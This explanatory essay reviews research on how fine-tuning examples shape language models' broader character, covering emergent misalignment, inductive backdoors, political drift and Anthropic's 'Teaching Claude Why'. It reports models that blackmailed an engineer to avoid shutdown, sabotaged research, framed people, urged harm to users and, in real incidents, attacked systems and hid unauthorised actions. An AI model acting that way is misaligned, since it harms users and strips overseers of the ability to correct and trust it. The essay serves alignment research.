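Even with perfect deduction, a learner's conclusions would be only as reliable as its premises. Some of those premises will be wrong, since models can absorb claims from documents that label them false. When a conclusion conflicts with something else the learner knows, as the inverse-cube law does with the Earth's orbit, the learner can deduce that at least one premise is false, but not which one. To decide which to give up, it has to weigh the evidence for each.

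## What do language models infer from examples of good or bad conduct?

Fine-tuning examples often show a model how to behave instead of giving it facts, and an example of conduct can fit as many rules as a sentence about Paris. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a program that stores files, and the assistant writes one with a security hole without mentioning it. A model trained on such exchanges could learn only the act of writing programs with holes. It could learn a rule about consequences, such as "do what harms the user", or about purpose, such as "try to harm the user unnoticed". Or it could learn to be the kind of assistant that would do this. These rules all lead to the same answers when users ask for programs, but they can lead to different ones when a user says something else, such as "I am bored".

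### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges of this kind. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, it gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. They called this spread from a narrow task "emergent misalignment", where "misaligned" conduct is conduct that goes against what people want from the model.

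As a control, the researchers kept the insecure programs but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples almost never gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code was the same in both experiments, but the context made it sabotage in the first and teaching material in the second. A model that had learned only from the surface of the code should have turned out the same both times.

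This suggests that purpose matters, but the new requests also changed other things. A student who asks for code with a security hole gets what they wanted, so nobody is harmed or deceived. The control therefore shows that the model didn't just learn a rule about the code, but it doesn't show whether the rule was about purpose, consequences, or the kind of assistant that would write the code.

Another training set, made up of number sequences, helps to show whether models learn to harm the user or to imitate a certain kind of speaker. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequences as the work of an AI instructed to be malicious, which tended to choose numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 13. In the comparison by Betley and colleagues, only these numbers and the insecure code led to emergent misalignment. A list of numbers hurts no one, so a model could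 hardly have learned to harm the user from it, but it could have learned to imitate the kind of speaker who would choose 666. Calling for AI to rule over humanity doesn't harm the person who asked either, but people expect a villainous AI to say it.

Further evidence comes from base models that the researchers trained on the same code while changing the name of whoever supplied it. The table shows how often the models then gave misaligned answers.

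| Who supplied the code | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistant" | 2.6% | 58.2% |
| "User_2" | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The name alone made a tenfold difference. "User_2" could be anyone, including a careless programmer, so a security hole is weak evidence of what else such a person would do. An assistant is supposed to help, so one that hands over dangerous code without warning is a more unusual character. At least in these models, what they inferred from the examples depended heavily on who appeared to be acting.

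The result also bears on a rival explanation discussed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Further training can make a network forget some of what it learned before, so fine-tuning might simply remove some of an assistant's safety training and expose patterns from internet text. This cannot happen in a base model, which has had no safety training, but forgetting may still play a part in finished assistants. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. It is hard to see how a model could have inferred a malicious character from good chemistry answers.

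### Why the broad rule wins

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. The paper shows that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without otherwise changing. Ordinary training on bad medical advice does not have this narrow effect, although many people would have guessed that it would.

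To get the narrow rule, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = L_examples + λ × KL, with KL = Σ p ln(p/q).

L_examples is the usual error on the harmful examples. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities p have moved from the original model's probabilities q on prompts where its behaviour should stay the same. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer with 99 percent probability and a harmful one with 1 percent. If the new model does the same, KL is 0. If it gives each answer half the time, KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.6. With this penalty, the model can lower its total loss only by confining the bad advice to the subject of the examples.

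The researchers compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower loss on the harmful examples for the same amount of change to the model. Edward Turner and colleagues had reported something similar in 2025 for bad medical advice, where narrow solutions needed larger changes to the weights to fit the examples equally well. The broad solution was also more stable, meaning that its fit suffered less when the researchers slightly disturbed the learned changes.

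A broad solution can require a smaller change to the model than a narrow one. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust only two numbers, a and b. Raising a makes harmful answers more likely on every subject, and raising b makes them more likely on medical questions only. The score for a harmful answer rises by a + b on medical questions and by a on all others. If the training examples require a rise of 4 on medical questions, the narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 4, and its size, measured by a² + b², is 16. The broad solution, a = 2 and b = 2, fits the examples just as well and has a size of 8, the smallest possible. It also raises the score by 2 on every other subject, although the examples don't require this.

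Training on medical questions affects answers on other subjects because every medical question is also a question. Both the general adjustment, a, and the medical one therefore help with every example, and splitting the change between them is most efficient. A KL penalty on other subjects penalises any increase in a and pushes the solution back towards a = 0. Weight decay similarly favours compact solutions in small networks, but in that case the compact solution was correct addition.

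Real models have far more than two numbers to adjust, and earlier training has made some adjustments easier than others. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets converged on the same direction in their representations, which the researchers could use to control the misaligned behaviour. The broad direction also affected how the model handled ordinary pre-training text more than the narrow one did. This suggests that fine-tuning largely strengthened something the model already used, perhaps to predict what villains say.

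Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but produced a model that behaved better on other subjects. The differences they found shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as would be expected if the differences were noise. In most of their experiments, a closer fit to the harmful examples went with worse behaviour on other subjects. They tried only a few schedules, so there may still be narrow solutions that are easy to reach in some other way.

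### Old names for birds

This mechanism does not require harmful examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with three passes through 208 examples. In each example, a user asked for the name of a bird species and the assistant gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards the model often behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the United States had 38 states, which was correct between 1876 and 1889.

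The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, comparing three hypotheses: the assistant is a modern assistant, a 19th-century speaker, or a modern assistant that talks like a 19th-century speaker only when the subject is birds. If a modern assistant gave an obsolete name once in a hundred answers, the chance of 208 in a row would be 1 in 10⁴¹⁶, which rules out the first hypothesis however plausible it was before. The other two fit the examples equally well, so adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change their relative probability. If the 19th-century speaker was 20 times as probable as the birds-only version before training, it is still 20 times as probable afterwards.

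The choice between them therefore depends on the prior. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by and about people of the 19th century, and none by anyone who wrote as if they lived in that century only when naming birds. They add that so little training probably could not create many new representations, so the model relied on those it already had. They offer this explanation after the fact and do not claim that it would have predicted the result.

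Under strong sampling, the size principle from the number game would heavily favour the narrow hypothesis over the general one. If the assistant uses old-fashioned language on every subject, it is a suspicious coincidence that all 208 examples are about birds. But fine-tuning usually scores a model only on its answers and takes the users' questions as given. The model is not scored on predicting that the questions are about birds, so the coincidence has no direct effect on what it learns, much as under weak sampling.

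### From economics to criminal justice

Companies fine-tune models on their own material, which may have a slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and had another model, Claude Opus 4, write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. The answers were in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and did not mention parties or politicians. They also passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

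The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and tested each copy with 500 prompts on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment, holidays and food. GPT-4.1 also rated each answer on a political scale from 0 to 1. On average, answers outside economics moved 0.186 to the right after the right-leaning training and 0.168 to the left after the left-leaning training. Answers to non-political questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. When three other models rated the answers, the pattern of scores was nearly the same. The fine-tuned models did ordinary arithmetic problems about as well as before.

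Training data with a more practical purpose had similar effects. Training on 62 questions about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts produced shifts about three quarters as large. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, produced a shift of 0.152 to the left. The effects were smaller in other tests. In Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an outside survey of political opinions, training moved the score only from +0.05 to +0.01 in one case and +0.07 in the other.

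Some of the results fit the idea that the models inferred a political identity from views on economics, but two complicate it. The researchers also asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing or left-wing views, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
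| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both models became more extreme in both directions. The one trained on right-leaning answers was slightly more extreme on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones. Whatever else it learned, it became more likely to go along with a leading question, which a coherent right-wing identity would not explain.

The other complication is that training on political views can also shift choices about physical direction. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 questions such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Before the training, it chose the option associated with "right" 47 percent of the time. This rose to about 54 percent after training on right-leaning economics and fell to about 41 percent after training on left-leaning economics. The model also chose starboard, a ship's right-hand side, more often, but its choices between east and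 west stayed evenly split. Economic views have no bearing on how to stir a pot, so the training seems to have strengthened both an abstraction, political leaning, and an accidental association with the words "left" and "right".

The tone of examples can matter as much as their content. The researchers wrote two accurate sets of answers about food safety, one in a plain scientific style and the other with the same facts in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. On questions about health, the scientific set made GPT-4.1 slightly less credulous (by 0.05 on a similar scale), and the magazine set made it much more credulous (by 0.48). The magazine set also made the model correct dangerous delusions less firmly, lowering its score for this from 0.74 to 0.58. Since the facts were the same, the model must have learned from the tone, which is a surface feature but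 also a good clue to what else a speaker believes. Part of the measured shift may be a change in style, because the credulity score also rose by 0.27 on unrelated control questions.

Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting. They put five of the economics examples in GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to answer in the same way. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects, it usually moved the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but less far. Prompting is therefore an easy but imperfect way to preview how a data set may generalise, since fine-tuning sometimes caused a large shift where the prompt had caused none. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, which used 200 examples and four passes through them.

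### How robust are these findings?

Language models judge the answers in nearly all of this research, and small differences between data sets can produce misleading results. For example, Rao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage reproduced emergent misalignment. In the second, just 40 safe examples undid most of it, and the model then stayed well behaved through the final round of risky advice. A few good examples seemed to be enough to reverse the misalignment and prevent it from returning.

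But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to match, the model again became misaligned in the third stage. It may have learned to use length as a cue for which kind of advice to give, though the experiment did not test this. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Their evidence supports this for recovery from misalignment, but the misalignment itself appeared in every setting they tried, and they studied only one model.

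Another worry is that fine-tuning might make a model less competent, and that a judge might mistake its bad answers for bad intentions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to separate the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets and tested eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model showed some kind of misconduct in a share r of its answers before training and r′ afterwards, its score was

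(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for getting worse that it used up. A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, gives 0.5. They measured competence separately, with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over all the data sets.

| Model | Misconduct score | Change in competence (percentage points) |
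|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Lost competence may explain part of Ministral's high score, but it cannot explain the scores of Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 8B, which stayed about as capable as before. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the harmful answers were the cause, not fine-tuning itself. The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging, but the training method may be the reason for one of them, Qwen3.8. The researchers trained small add-on sets of weights, and in Qwen3.8 these did not reach the parts that pass information between words in 48 of its 64 layers.

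The benchmark results also give reason to doubt how widely the original finding holds. On average across these models, training on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, though it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the benchmark's scale. Training on incorrect financial advice produced misaligned answers to those questions 18 percent of the time. Training consisted of a single pass through each data set, so more training on insecure code might have had a larger effect.

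Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misalignment on the original questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. These profiles should have been more alike if all bad examples taught a model the same bad character. The training data evidently affects which kinds of misconduct a model shows, even if Soligo and colleagues are right that there is a shared direction for misalignment.

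### Examples that come with reasons

A few bad examples can spoil a model's character. Whether a few good ones improve it depends on what they contain, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, Claude and other models had sometimes behaved very badly in invented situations. In one, a model about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. Other tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

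Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, took the unethical option in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take that option. They then produced new transcripts for the same kind of situation by instructing the model to think carefully about its values, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in these transcripts, but was more likely to discuss why. A different data set consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, with no situations like those in the tests.

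| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first set achieved strikingly little, considering how closely it resembled the tests. In every transcript the assistant did the right thing, but often by ignoring the temptation and getting on with its work. A model can imitate this behaviour without learning anything about what makes blackmail wrong. When the assistant explains that it won't use private information to coerce someone, the explanation also applies to cases without an engineer or an affair.

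The advice examples show the same thing, though they share almost nothing on the surface with the blackmail test. The assistant is advising a user, so it faces no temptation and takes no action itself, but the same considerations decide what to do. The researchers had the model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, training on the same dilemmas left the rate at 19 percent, so the subject alone was not enough either.

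The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. The instruction that produced them also told the model to be transparent and to respect established rules, so the new answers may have been better in other ways. The rewriting step also improved the advice as a whole. An experiment that kept each answer and removed only its reasons would test this more directly. The effect was not due to the number of examples, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each data set to 8,000 transcripts.

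The model trained on advice also did better on a wider assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on test-like situations. The same difference appeared in released models, where training on test-like situations improved test scores more than behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not.

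Kutasov and colleagues tried a still more indirect method. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

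OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chats and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. OpenAI describes these as early negative results. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, any of which could explain why their results differed.

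In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who tested three kinds of situation and warned that others might still lead to harm, but it is a reason not to treat their 1 percent figure as a measure of how widely good conduct had generalised.

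### Too broad or too narrow

Models seem to learn too much from examples of insecure code and too little from 10,000 examples of resisting temptation. One likely reason is the difference in how probable the model considered those examples before training. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted temptation in 78 percent of the tests. If it gave the good action a probability of 0.78, learning to take it every time would lower its error on that choice by only ln(1/0.78), or 0.25. If an assistant gives an answer only one time in a hundred, learning to give it every time lowers the error by 4.6. A well-behaved assistant almost never hides security holes in its code, so training on examples of this puts strong pressure on it to change. A change of character would account for all of those examples at once, whereas a mostly good assistant can match examples of good behaviour without such a change.

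This fits the finding that including reasons in the examples helps. An assistant that usually ignored temptations would have been unlikely to explain its values at length, so the examples with reasons left more for the model to learn. However, this account is only a sketch, and it does not predict how broadly a model will generalise from a surprising example. For instance, training on obsolete bird names led a model to answer as if it were in an earlier century, but the training could have led the model only to favour old reference books.

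Developers can limit how far a model generalises from examples by adding training data from other subjects in which it should behave as before. Graham and colleagues tried this by mixing their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. After the right-leaning training, the model's answers still shifted clearly in only two of ten subjects outside economics. After the left-leaning training, they still did in all ten, at about half the original strength. Developers using this method have to anticipate which subjects need protection, and few would have thought to include questions about the number of American states.

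Developers can make a lesson broader by varying the circumstances that should not matter. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as the ability to send emails. Those examples fitted "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" equally well, but the two lessons differ in the blackmail test, where the model acts on its own and can send emails. Kutasov and colleagues later added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of the conversations. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them, but the model's conduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster during training.
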